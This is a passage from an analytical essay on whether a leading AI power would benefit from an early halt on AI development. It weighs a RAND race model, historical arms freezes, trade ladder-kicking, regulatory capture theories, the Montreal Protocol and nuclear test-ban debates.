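An early AI trigger resembles such a bargain, since the leader would accept a limit on itself to limit everyone else. But the conditions that made the bargain work after 1945 are mostly missing. Ikenberry expects such bargains to be easiest when the leader is far ahead and the states are democracies, whose commitments are harder to undo. The American lead in models is only months, and China is not a democracy. A laggard half a year behind has less to fear from an unrestrained leader than Western Europe had in 1945, and a better chance of improving its terms by waiting. A leader that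 wanted to lock in its position would probably have to offer more than its own restraint, such as a share of its knowledge.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below a half. Any acceleration imposes an expected loss c on both.

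Accelerating alone improves a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. Everything therefore depends on whether

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If the left side is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they face a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because each still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to. With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.3, the left side is 12, so the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma if c were 10 and a coordination game if it were 15.

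The model describes pacing better than a trigger because its baseline strategy is slower development, not a halt. It also begins with nobody ahead, and adding a lead changes who is tempted to cheat. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the leader would win with probability 0.8 if both went slowly and 0.95 if it alone accelerated, while the laggard could raise its chance from 0.2 to 0.5 by accelerating alone. With the same payoffs, cheating is worth 9 to the leader and 18 to the laggard. If cheating carried an expected loss of 12, the leader would keep to a slow pace and the laggard would not. A leader may find restraint easy simply because it preserves odds that already favour the leader.

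Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because the interim returns then matter more. In the simplest version, where each country commits permanently to one pace, the net temptation to race has one-ninth as much weight when the chance of arrival is 10 percent as when it is 50 percent. Countries therefore have a reason to agree early, while AGI is still unlikely to arrive in the next round, that doesn't depend on preserving anyone's lead.

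If the countries can also punish cheating by racing for ever after, restraint can hold when AGI is distant enough and mutual restraint benefits them more in the meantime than mutual racing. But punishment is possible only if there is a next round. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the first shot kills, the threat of retaliation deters neither of them, however long they expect to be neighbours. An AI agreement would have the same weakness near the level at which AI confers a decisive advantage.

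Abraham and colleagues say their results could change if countries have different payoffs or perceive the risks differently, or if the second mover has an advantage because it can learn from the first. A leader's choice of trigger depends on these factors, so the model offers little help in judging whether a particular leader wants an early trigger for its own benefit. It is most useful for showing why fear has to be shared and why each side needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

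### When the laggard has reason to stop first

An online essay, *Pause from behind losing heroically*, argues that the laggard should sometimes stop first. In its model, whoever wins the race to superintelligence either controls the world or loses control of the superintelligence, which then kills everyone. Pausing before the end of the race makes losing control less likely, so a laggard that is certain to lose should want the leader to be careful. If the laggard stops and proves that it has stopped, the leader no longer has a reason to hurry.

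Stopping makes sense for the laggard only if four conditions hold: it cannot catch up at present speeds, the leader will not slow down enough out of caution to be overtaken, the laggard would rather live under the leader than have AI take over, and a second-best system would be of no great use to it. The laggard does not need to be sure that the leader will pause too. If there is a 20 percent chance that the leader will, and its pause would cut the risk of takeover by five percentage points, stopping cuts the risk by one point on average, and the laggard gives up nothing it could have won.

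The leader has reason to pause in turn if it can see whether the laggard resumes, if restarting when the laggard does would keep the leader ahead, and if no new method that would let the laggard overtake it appears during the pause. The leader's position is then safe, so it can use the time to reduce the danger.

This is compatible with the prediction that leaders favour freezes when their lead is shrinking, because the two arguments concern different kinds of halt. A treaty that holds everyone in place protects a fragile lead, but an informal pause does not, so only a leader with a secure lead can safely pause informally.

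The laggard's conditions do not fit the present race well. Chinese labs are months behind and can copy, and a second-best model is clearly worth having. The leader could make the laggard's position more hopeless by restricting its access to chips or racing harder, but the essay warns that racing makes the world more dangerous if the laggard does not then stop. In May 2026 its author disowned most of the argument, writing that progress might be too abrupt for such a sequence of pauses and that a short pause would probably not be enough to make superintelligence safe. The narrow point that still holds is that a laggard with no hope of winning loses little by agreeing to a halt.

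### Russia's arms standstill of 1898

Three attempts to freeze armaments offer a rough test of the prediction. Russia, which was behind, made the earliest. On 24 August 1898 its foreign minister, Count Muraviev, handed the ambassadors in St Petersburg a proposal for an international conference, which Tsar Nicholas II made public a few days later. The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 3 September quoted its aims as universal peace and "a possible reduction of excessive armaments". *Mr. Hitchcock to Mr. Day*, a telegram from the American ambassador to Washington, said the conference would consider "decreased armaments".

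Russia wanted something closer to a freeze in place. According to Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, it aimed to end the growth of armaments without disturbing existing levels or the balance of power. Muraviev's second circular, of January 1899, supports this reading with the phrase "placing a term on the present progressive augmentation of armaments" (reproduced in *The Czar and Disarmament*).

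Russia had a very large army and not enough money to keep it modern. In its first note, quoted by 239 Days, Russia complained that the most advanced weapons of the day were "destined tomorrow to lose all value" through some new discovery. France had just adopted a field gun that fired far faster than older artillery, and Russia would have to pay for something similar. The Spectator repeated a report by the Times correspondent that the cost of quick-firing guns had shocked the Tsar, though the magazine thought the estimate of £12 million exaggerated. A standstill would have spared Russia that cost and preserved the value of its large army.

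The proposal was not simply a trick, since the Russian government contained a wish for peace as well as a wish for relief from an expensive arms race. In October The Spectator summarised a Daily News correspondent's interviews with senior Russian officials. The correspondent found the Tsar's appeal fully sincere and the finance minister jubilant at the prospect of fewer demands for money.

Foreign observers disagreed about who would benefit. The Auckland Star's *International Disarmament* reported on 1 September 1898 that German Socialists called the plan a Russian trick, while most Germans welcomed it because it would end French hopes of Russian help. By January, according to The Spectator, the Continental press was respectful but uniformly discouraging. The magazine thought Austria would gain most from a standstill, yet Austrian papers called the proposals impractical, and one in Vienna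 inferred that Russia must be expecting a war.

At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia met resistance and dropped its own disarmament project. In Istyagin's view, it had already made its political and propaganda gains. The conference only expressed a wish that governments study the question. Istyagin adds that after the war with Japan, the Tsar and his government opposed any limit on armaments in principle. In 1898 Russia had expected its position to get worse, but by the end of the war in 1905 it had lost most of its fleet and needed to rebuild, so a standstill would have fixed it at its weakest.

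Russia's example therefore counts against the simple idea that it is leaders who seek freezes. It fits the broader version in Fearon's theory, where the state that expects to decline wants a freeze, whether it is ahead or behind.

### Britain's naval proposal of 1907

Britain was ahead when it made its proposal. In March 1907, before the second Hague conference, the Liberal prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, argued in The Nation for limits on armaments. His government planned to start two large battleships that year and to add a third only if the conference failed to reach an agreement.

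Britain was still far ahead at sea, but its lead had become less secure. HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own large stock, so Germany could compete in the new type from a much more equal start. When Campbell-Bannerman made his offer in March 1907, Britain had the only finished ship of that type, and Germany did not start building its first until that summer. The inequality predicts that a leader with a shrinking lead would make an offer at such a moment. But the Liberals also wanted money for social reform, and Campbell-Bannerman had long disliked military spending, so the timing alone does not show why he made the offer.

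Germany was behind but catching up, and it responded as a state in that position should. Its chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag on 30 April that Germany would leave the discussion to those powers that expected something to come of it. The conference passed a resolution calling for further study. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year, and the two countries spent heavily competing over the lead that Britain might have frozen.

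### The nuclear freeze of 1982–83

In the early 1980s, an American mass movement called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, then passed a version of it in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The Senate voted it down that October.

President Reagan opposed the freeze because he believed that the United States was behind. At a press conference in March 1982 he said that the Soviet Union had a definite margin of superiority. A year later, in a speech to evangelical Christians, he argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up and prevent the United States from modernising its ageing forces. New American bombers and missiles were on the way, so a freeze would have come just before he expected his country's position to improve.

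His view of the balance was open to dispute. The Soviet Union had more warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had more on submarines and bombers, and many supporters of the freeze thought the two sides were roughly equal. The Soviet lead was clearer in medium-range missiles in Europe, where the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20 and the United States had nothing comparable until the end of 1983. In this category, the Soviet Union behaved like a leader whose advantage was about to shrink. In March 1982 Leonid Brezhnev announced a halt to new deployments in the European part of the Soviet Union, on condition that the United States did not prepare to deploy its own missiles.

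The American missiles arrived, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap the whole class. Reagan's refusal had not ruled out a later agreement, but it meant several more years of deployments and of the risk of nuclear war. Campaigners had protested for a freeze because they feared such a war. The Soviet government may have shared that fear, but a freeze would also have let it keep an advantage in Europe that it was about to lose.

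## Ladder-kicking in trade and industry regulation

A leader can also protect its position by ladder-kicking, which means pressing for rules against the methods it used to get ahead. The phrase comes from the German economist Friedrich List's 1841 book *The National System of Political Economy*, which accused Britain of growing rich behind trade barriers and then recommending free trade to everyone else.

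### List's case against Britain

Friedrich List believed that a country starting late could not build up industry under free trade. Suppose a British mill sells a bolt of cloth for 10 shillings, and a new German mill would need 13 until its workers gained experience. German buyers would choose the British cloth, so nobody would open the German mill. A tariff of 4 shillings would raise the price of British cloth to 14, and the German mill could sell at 13. If experience then brought its costs down to 9, it could do without the tariff. Economists call this case for temporary protection the infant-industry argument. The risk is that the mill's costs never fall and German buyers go on paying extra without getting a competitive industry in return.

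List drew his evidence from statements by British ministers. In 1721, when Britain banned Indian manufactures, George I's ministers declared that a nation could become rich and powerful only by importing raw materials and exporting manufactured goods. Later ministers told Parliament that North America should not make even a horseshoe nail. In 1786, however, the prime minister, William Pitt, argued for a commercial treaty with France on the ground that nature had suited France to farming and wine and Britain to manufacturing, so the two could enrich each other like merchants in different lines of business. List wrote that whoever reaches the top "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". In his view, Britain had taken up Adam Smith's arguments for free trade to stop other nations from copying its earlier policy.

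Britain's change of policy does not prove bad faith. Britain still had heavy tariffs when Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and much of the book attacks them. List inferred Pitt's motive from Britain's interest, but a minister who believed Smith would have made much the same speech as one who wanted to hold France back.

List also thought that Britain had bungled the attempt. After the Napoleonic wars, he argued, continental Europe and the United States would gladly have sold Britain food and raw materials in exchange for manufactured goods. But British landowners wanted high grain prices, and the Corn Laws kept foreign grain out. Countries that could not sell their grain to Britain built their own factories instead, and the United States protected its factories with the tariff of 1828. If he was right, a leader can persuade others not to catch up only by making it worth their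 while, and powerful groups at home may block the necessary concessions.

In the 1820s George Canning, the British foreign secretary, went to Paris to recommend freer trade to the French prime minister, Joseph de Villèle. According to List, Villèle replied that more foreign competition suited Britain at its advanced stage, but that French manufacturers still needed protection, and that France would follow Canning's example once it suited France to do so. Villèle didn't need to decide whether Canning was sincere to give that answer. France was also free to refuse, whereas China and Japan had to accept treaties in the mid-nineteenth century that Western powers forced on them and that held their tariffs to about 5 percent.

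### Chang's evidence and the rules he opposes

In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang extended the accusation to most of today's rich countries. Chang writes that from 1721 until it adopted free trade around 1860, Britain promoted its industries with measures much like those Japan and South Korea used later. The United States had the most heavily protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War, and began pressing free trade on others once it was ahead. Chang quotes a prediction by Ulysses Grant, president from 1869 to 1877, that America would adopt free trade within 200 years, when it had "gotten out of protection all that it can offer".

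His paper for History & Policy (2002) cites the economic historian Nye's finding that France's average tariff was significantly lower than Britain's throughout the first half of the nineteenth century. Such averages can mislead, because Britain raised much of its customs revenue from tea, sugar, tobacco and wine, and taxing goods that a country hardly produces protects few of its factories. The American case is stronger, since American tariffs fell heavily on imported manufactures that competed with domestic ones.

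In *The real lesson for developing countries*, Chang objects to the pressure that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) now put on poor countries to adopt free trade and strong patent laws. WTO members accept limits on their tariffs and, apart from the poorest, may not subsidise exports of manufactured goods. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, in force since 1995, also requires them to grant patents of at least 20 years in nearly all fields of technology. Developing countries had extra years to comply, and the poorest have had even longer.

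The patent rules fit List's image especially well, because patents stop others from copying inventions, and today's rich countries once copied a great deal. Chang points out that Switzerland had no patent law until 1907. The Netherlands abolished its law in 1869 because it considered patents monopolies at odds with free markets, and didn't have another until 1912. Many other countries let their own citizens patent foreigners' inventions until late in the nineteenth century. Prospect's *Free trade fallacy* describes the later change of heart as "the poachers turned gamekeepers". Chang wants the WTO to let developing countries use tariffs and subsidies more freely and grant weaker patents.

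### Whether tariffs caused the growth

In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Douglas Irwin (2004) objected that countries can grow under tariffs without growing because of them. The United States began with a literate population, widespread land ownership, secure property and a large internal market, and Irwin thinks that even very inefficient trade policies could not have stopped it from growing. He cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that the United States overtook Britain in income per person mainly by raising productivity in services, which tariffs on manufactures did not protect. The objection is older than Chang's book. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say accepted that nations had grown rich under tariffs but thought they had done so despite them, and List complained that Say expected readers to take his word for it.

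Irwin's other main criticism is that Chang chose countries that had become rich and then found that they had used tariffs. Irwin writes that a doctor who studied only people with long lives might find that some smoked, but would need to know whether smoking was even more common among those who died young. Latin American history supports this criticism, since several countries there had tariffs as high as those of the United States in the late nineteenth century but industrialised far less.

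Chang answered that the countries that failed to develop had generally followed free-market policies, and that state intervention, though it sometimes failed, had a better record. India under British rule and China under its treaties had low tariffs and fell behind, as he would expect. But the wider comparison doesn't settle the matter for either side, because foreign powers interfered in much more than trade in both countries, and Japan began to industrialise while treaties still limited its tariffs.

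In 2009 Chang defended his history in The New York Review of Books against William Easterly, a former World Bank economist. He cited a study by Lehmann and O'Rourke as showing that most of today's rich countries had protected industry far more than agriculture. Easterly replied that the study covered only ten countries, from 1875 to 1913, and that only Australia fitted that description. Of the other nine, three had protected manufacturing somewhat more, two had protected agriculture somewhat more, and four were tied or mixed.

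Chang and Easterly also disagreed about recent growth. Chang had written that income per person in developing countries grew by 3 percent a year from 1960 to 1980, when governments intervened more, and by 1.5 percent a year over the next two decades. Easterly argued that growth was just as strong from 1983 to 2008. Chang objected that this period leaves out a recession and that its growth owed much to China and India, which in his view never embraced free-market policies. Easterly replied that both countries had moved a long way towards such policies.

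Irwin also doubts that anyone has kicked the ladder away. Article XVIII of the main trade agreement lets governments protect selected industries to promote development, and he thinks many governments choose not to because their earlier attempts failed. However, that exception covers trade measures and does not loosen the patent rules.

Irwin is more convincing than Chang about causes, because Chang shows that countries could grow rich behind tariffs but not that they needed tariffs to do so. Rich countries are still inconsistent, since they used the policies they now discourage. But the more serious charge, that they are keeping other countries poor, holds only if those policies help countries grow, which Chang did not prove.

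### Applying the argument to AI

An AI trigger counts as ladder-kicking in the same sense only if the leader has taken the step that the rule forbids, the laggard needs that step to catch up, and the step is not dangerous in itself.

Whether the leader has already taken the step that a halt forbids depends on the form of the halt. If the leader is at 100 and the laggard at 94, a freeze in place forbids the laggard to climb the six points that the leader has already climbed. A grandfathered trigger at 97 forbids only the last three. A common ceiling at 100 forbids only what nobody has yet built, so the laggard cannot complain that the leader has already taken the forbidden step.

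A freeze clearly blocks a step the laggard needs, because it cannot catch up without passing through the levels in between. It might get much of the economic benefit by renting the leader's systems, but the leader could then cut it off. It is less clear how much a laggard needs any particular method that a rule might ban. Distillation is the closest thing in AI to the Swiss and Dutch copying of foreign inventions. It has probably saved Chinese labs months of work, so an effective ban would slow them considerably without stopping them. The leading lab has no stronger model to distil, but American labs did train their systems on books and web pages, often without the owners' permission, so a Chinese developer could fairly accuse them of opposing copying after relying on it themselves.

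AI differs from trade most in its danger. A tariff raises prices in the country that imposes it and reduces its trading partners' sales, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people everywhere. A leader that took a risk before anyone understood it may have good reason to ask others not to repeat it. But this defence is harder to make for a freeze at present abilities if the leader keeps selling its own system at 100, because it would have to explain why a level that is safe enough for its own customers is too dangerous for the laggard to reach.

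The leader might argue that the laggard has weaker safeguards, or that it publishes its models' parameters, which nobody can then recall. Both could be true, but a rule that required safeguards or restricted publication would address these problems directly while still letting the laggard catch up. A common ceiling is easier to defend on grounds of danger, since it forbids only levels that nobody has reached.

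### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that it also has to obey if the rule raises its rivals' costs sufficiently more than its own. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens in a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more without losing sales. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

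Suppose the dominant firm sells 60 units at a price of 10 and a cost of 6, while small rivals sell 40. A new testing rule adds 1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and 3 to the rivals'. If the dominant firm keeps selling 60 units, the price rises by

3 / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × r)),

where s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and r is the percentage by which rivals expand their sales in response to the same rise. Let s be 0.6 and r be 2. If customers find the product hard to do without, e might be 0.4, and the price rises by 2. If they can easily do without it, e might be 4, and the price rises by only 0.5.

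| | Before the rule | After, if customers need the product | After, if they can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Dominant firm's cost per unit | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Dominant firm's sales | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rivals' sales | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Dominant firm's profit | 240 | 300 | 210 |

In the middle column, the rule costs the dominant firm 60, but its profit still rises by 60 because customers pay 2 more for every unit. In the last column, the dominant firm loses money even though its rivals lose half their sales, so hurting competitors is not enough to make a rule profitable.

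Salop and Scheffman compare raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can pay at once, even if no rival leaves the market. They mention an American coal case that Oliver Williamson had analysed in 1968. An industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small mines because they used more labour than large mechanised ones. Salop and Scheffman also note that a compulsory product standard can shut rivals out while costing a dominant firm almost nothing.

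Many of the costs of AI regulation are fixed, so they do not grow with sales. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, the traditional theory concentrated on costs that do. If a safety evaluation costs $20 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the evaluation, and one with $100 million spends 20%. This cost need not change the small developer's prices, but it could lead the developer to stop building frontier models. Critics who accuse large AI firms of wanting regulation for their own benefit usually have something like this in mind.

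A halt differs from a testing requirement because the next model it prevents is usually the leader's. It could still benefit the established firms as a group. According to Salop and Scheffman, a cost increase that falls equally on every firm can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter and customers have few alternatives. A halt could have a similar effect by letting all the leading developers stop paying for larger training runs while still charging for existing models. Users would not get better models and might pay more for the old ones.

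Their model counts only the gains and losses of firms and customers. Safety rules exist mainly to prevent harm to everybody else, so a rule that looks like a pure loss in the model can still be worth having.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its title from laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they had no legal competition for a day. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

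The bootleggers' support may affect what kind of Sunday closing law passes, since they want the shops shut but don't want the police to pursue illegal sellers. It doesn't make the Baptists insincere, and it is little evidence of whether Sunday closing is a good idea. Something similar happened with American power stations in 1977, when Congress required new coal-fired plants to remove a share of the sulphur from their emissions however clean their coal was. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the West, which would often have cut pollution more cheaply.

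In an AI agreement, the corresponding details would include whether existing models are exempt and who pays for the tests. A supporter who cares only about danger should accept changes to these details that leave everyone just as safe, while one who wants to keep a lead would resist any change that let rivals catch up.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used to cool refrigerators, propel sprays and make foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the theory but promised to stop production if credible evidence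 showed a danger to health.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely, and it joined other American firms in a lobby group that opposed new limits. When governments began to negotiate a treaty, each side proposed a rule that it already met and that would have put most of the burden on the other side. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to restrict sprays, as most of them had done. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it had already adopted and which left its factories room to expand.

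In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring. In September 1986 the American lobby group and DuPont both backed international limits on CFCs. DuPont had several reasons. The evidence of danger was getting stronger, and an environmental group's lawsuit was pushing the American government towards new rules. If the United States acted alone, those rules would not restrict DuPont's foreign competitors.

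DuPont could also expect to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its sales, and many firms knew how to make them. Substitutes would be harder to make and could sell for several times the price, but few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A worldwide limit would create demand for substitutes, and smaller producers without large research laboratories would find it hard to develop their own.

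European governments and producers were suspicious. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that some Europeans thought the Americans were using an ozone scare to help their own industry, and that DuPont secretly had substitutes ready. The second suspicion was probably wrong, since DuPont had only just restarted its research and had no replacement ready for most uses. The first was understandable, because American firms stood to gain. The Europeans had commercial motives too. They exported about a third of the CFCs they made, and producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France wanted to keep that trade.

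In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. DuPont resisted going further, and in early March 1988 it told three American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial interests had hardly changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence, or the public reaction to it, probably prompted the decision.

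Poorer countries could have argued, with some reason, that the Montreal Protocol was ladder-kicking. Rich countries had used CFCs for decades, while families in China and India were just starting to buy refrigerators. A limit based on 1986 levels would also have favoured the countries that used the most that year. The treaty therefore gave a ten-year delay to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, at a time when Americans were using more than a kilogram each. During the delay, those countries could increase their use up to the 0.3 kilogram level.

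China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, partly because they would have to buy substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals from foreign companies. In London in 1990, governments created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund paid for much of the change, but rich countries' firms still controlled some of the technology, and Indian manufacturers later complained that the owners of patents on one of the main substitutes were asking too much for a licence.

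Industrial countries stopped nearly all production of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The rule was right even though DuPont had helped bring it about and profited from it. A European government that had rejected the Montreal Protocol because of DuPont's motives would have helped prolong serious harm.

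The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol also acted before they had proof, as supporters of an early AI trigger want governments to do now. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the strongest evidence came in the months after the signing. But the damage built up over decades, so governments could begin with modest cuts and tighten them as they learned more. Governments might not have that time with AI if capabilities rose suddenly.

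## Nuclear test bans and nonproliferation

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI than cloth or refrigerants, because the states that negotiated limits on them also feared attack from one another. The American government has declassified much of what its officials said in private. Soviet and Chinese files are far less open, so historians know more about why the United States, as the leading state, made its proposals than about why its rivals accepted or refused them.

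### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had fewer than a dozen. That month Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator.

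Evatt sent the Australian government the passage that set out the order of steps (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). The members would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and fix the penalties. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

Until its last step, the Baruch Plan resembled a grandfathered trigger. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb project and open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while American factories went on making bombs. After the last step, no country would have been allowed any bombs. But Baruch gave no date for that step, and he made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate might have blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over three years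 after Baruch's speech. If the controls had taken four years to set up, the American monopoly would have lasted about ten months longer than it did. The United States would also have had the shorter breakout time if the agreement later collapsed, because only its engineers had already built bombs.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, argued in September 1944 that the American nuclear lead would last no more than three or four years. They thought that only international agreements could then protect the country from the bigger bombs of an arms race. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), on which Baruch drew, accepted that the United States would have to share its knowledge but proposed doing so in stages. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away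 our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Fear of Soviet cheating is enough to explain this order of steps, though Truman may have wanted to keep the monopoly for its own sake.

The Soviet government had the same fear in reverse. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that on 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban producing or using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. His draft allowed three months to destroy the stocks and left inspection until later. The American lead in weapons would have disappeared almost at once, and a secret Soviet project could have continued. In later UN debates, Soviet speakers complained that Baruch's plan postponed everything essential and made eliminating the bomb depend on a series of slow and difficult conditions.

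That was a fair criticism, but it may not be why Moscow refused. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces papers from his files, most of which concern the negotiations in the last three months of 1946. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. A better order of steps might therefore have changed nothing. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

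### Washington's argument over a test halt

By the mid-1950s both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs. Between 1953 and 1958 they and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. The largest American explosion, in 1954, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Soviet Union, which was behind in warhead design, had been calling for a test ban since the middle of the decade, and the United States had resisted.

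President Eisenhower saw early on that a halt to nuclear testing might suit the country that was ahead. In August 1956 he told Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the United States could accept one because its weapons were superior, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. He had heard this from the physicist Isidor Rabi. At a White House meeting in October 1957, Rabi added a more specific reason. American scientists believed that the warhead for the new Soviet long-range missile had a defect, and that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere a few miles away could make it misfire. If the Soviet Union kept testing, it would discover what it lacked. Eisenhower recalled often saying that if the United States was ahead it should agree to stop, to "freeze our advantage", according to the minutes in Foreign Relations of the United States'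 *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

A panel under another physicist, Hans Bethe, studied the question in early 1958. The explosive power of a warhead of a given weight has a limit, and the United States was already close to it for heavy warheads. Suppose the limit is 100, the best American warhead gives 90 and the best Soviet one gives 60. If both sides keep testing, the American design can gain at most 10 and the Soviet one 40, so the gap of 30 shrinks towards zero. If both stop, the gap stays at 30. For this reason, the panel expected the Soviet Union to improve faster than the United States after 1958. But the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, shows that the panel's members disagreed on whether a halt would be a net military advantage.

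The Defense Department accepted much of this reasoning but still opposed a halt. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) circulated the views of the department's deputy secretary, Donald Quarles. Quarles thought that the gap would narrow whether or not testing continued, but more slowly without tests. Even so, he agreed with the military chiefs that a halt would be a "distinct disadvantage" to the United States. He cared less about the gap between the two countries' best designs than about whether American weapons could do what American strategy required. Soviet rockets could lift heavier loads, so the Soviets could make do with less efficient warheads. The United States wanted light warheads for its submarines and small ones to offset larger communist armies, and developing either kind required more tests.

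Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, disagreed. His committee met in Puerto Rico in April 1958 and concluded that a halt after Hardtack, that year's American test series, would leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, a position it could not otherwise keep. On 26 April Killian put this case to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's outside advisers and questioned the need for five more years of testing to make marginal improvements. According to the record enclosed with *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958), Dulles was more worried about foreign opinion. He thought the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies over the next few years, and asked whether better weapons were worth its "moral isolation".

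At the same meeting, Dulles considered and dropped a proposal to reserve outer space for peaceful uses. It might have ended missile tests while the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Killian's experts had warned that if tests stopped soon, the Soviet Union might have a working long-range missile and the United States might not. His committee also worried that Moscow would itself propose a ban on missile tests, and thought that an early American move on nuclear tests would make it harder for Moscow to link the two. The same officials considered halts to nuclear and missile tests in the same week, and they backed away from the one that would have kept their own country behind. This is the best evidence that relative advantage influenced what the American government was willing to freeze.

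In October 1958, Gray recorded the views of two weapons laboratory directors in *Note From Gray to Goodpaster*. Edward Teller of Livermore said that a moratorium would not benefit the United States in any case. He expected the Soviet Union to cheat by testing underground, where it might muffle an explosion or pass it off as an earthquake. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos agreed that the United States was technically ahead but thought that this "actually means nothing", since the Soviet Union already had bombs that could destroy the largest American cities.

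Teller also tried to influence the definition of a test. Teller (1958) argued in *TWX to General Starbird* that an explosion was a permissible experiment if its nuclear energy was no greater than the energy of the chemical explosive that set it off. He also wanted the government to allow militarily useful explosions up to at least 100 tons, because nobody could detect them reliably. His argument about detection was serious, but the limit he suggested would have let his laboratory go on working. AI developers could influence the definition of a trigger in a similar way, for example by calling a large training run an evaluation.

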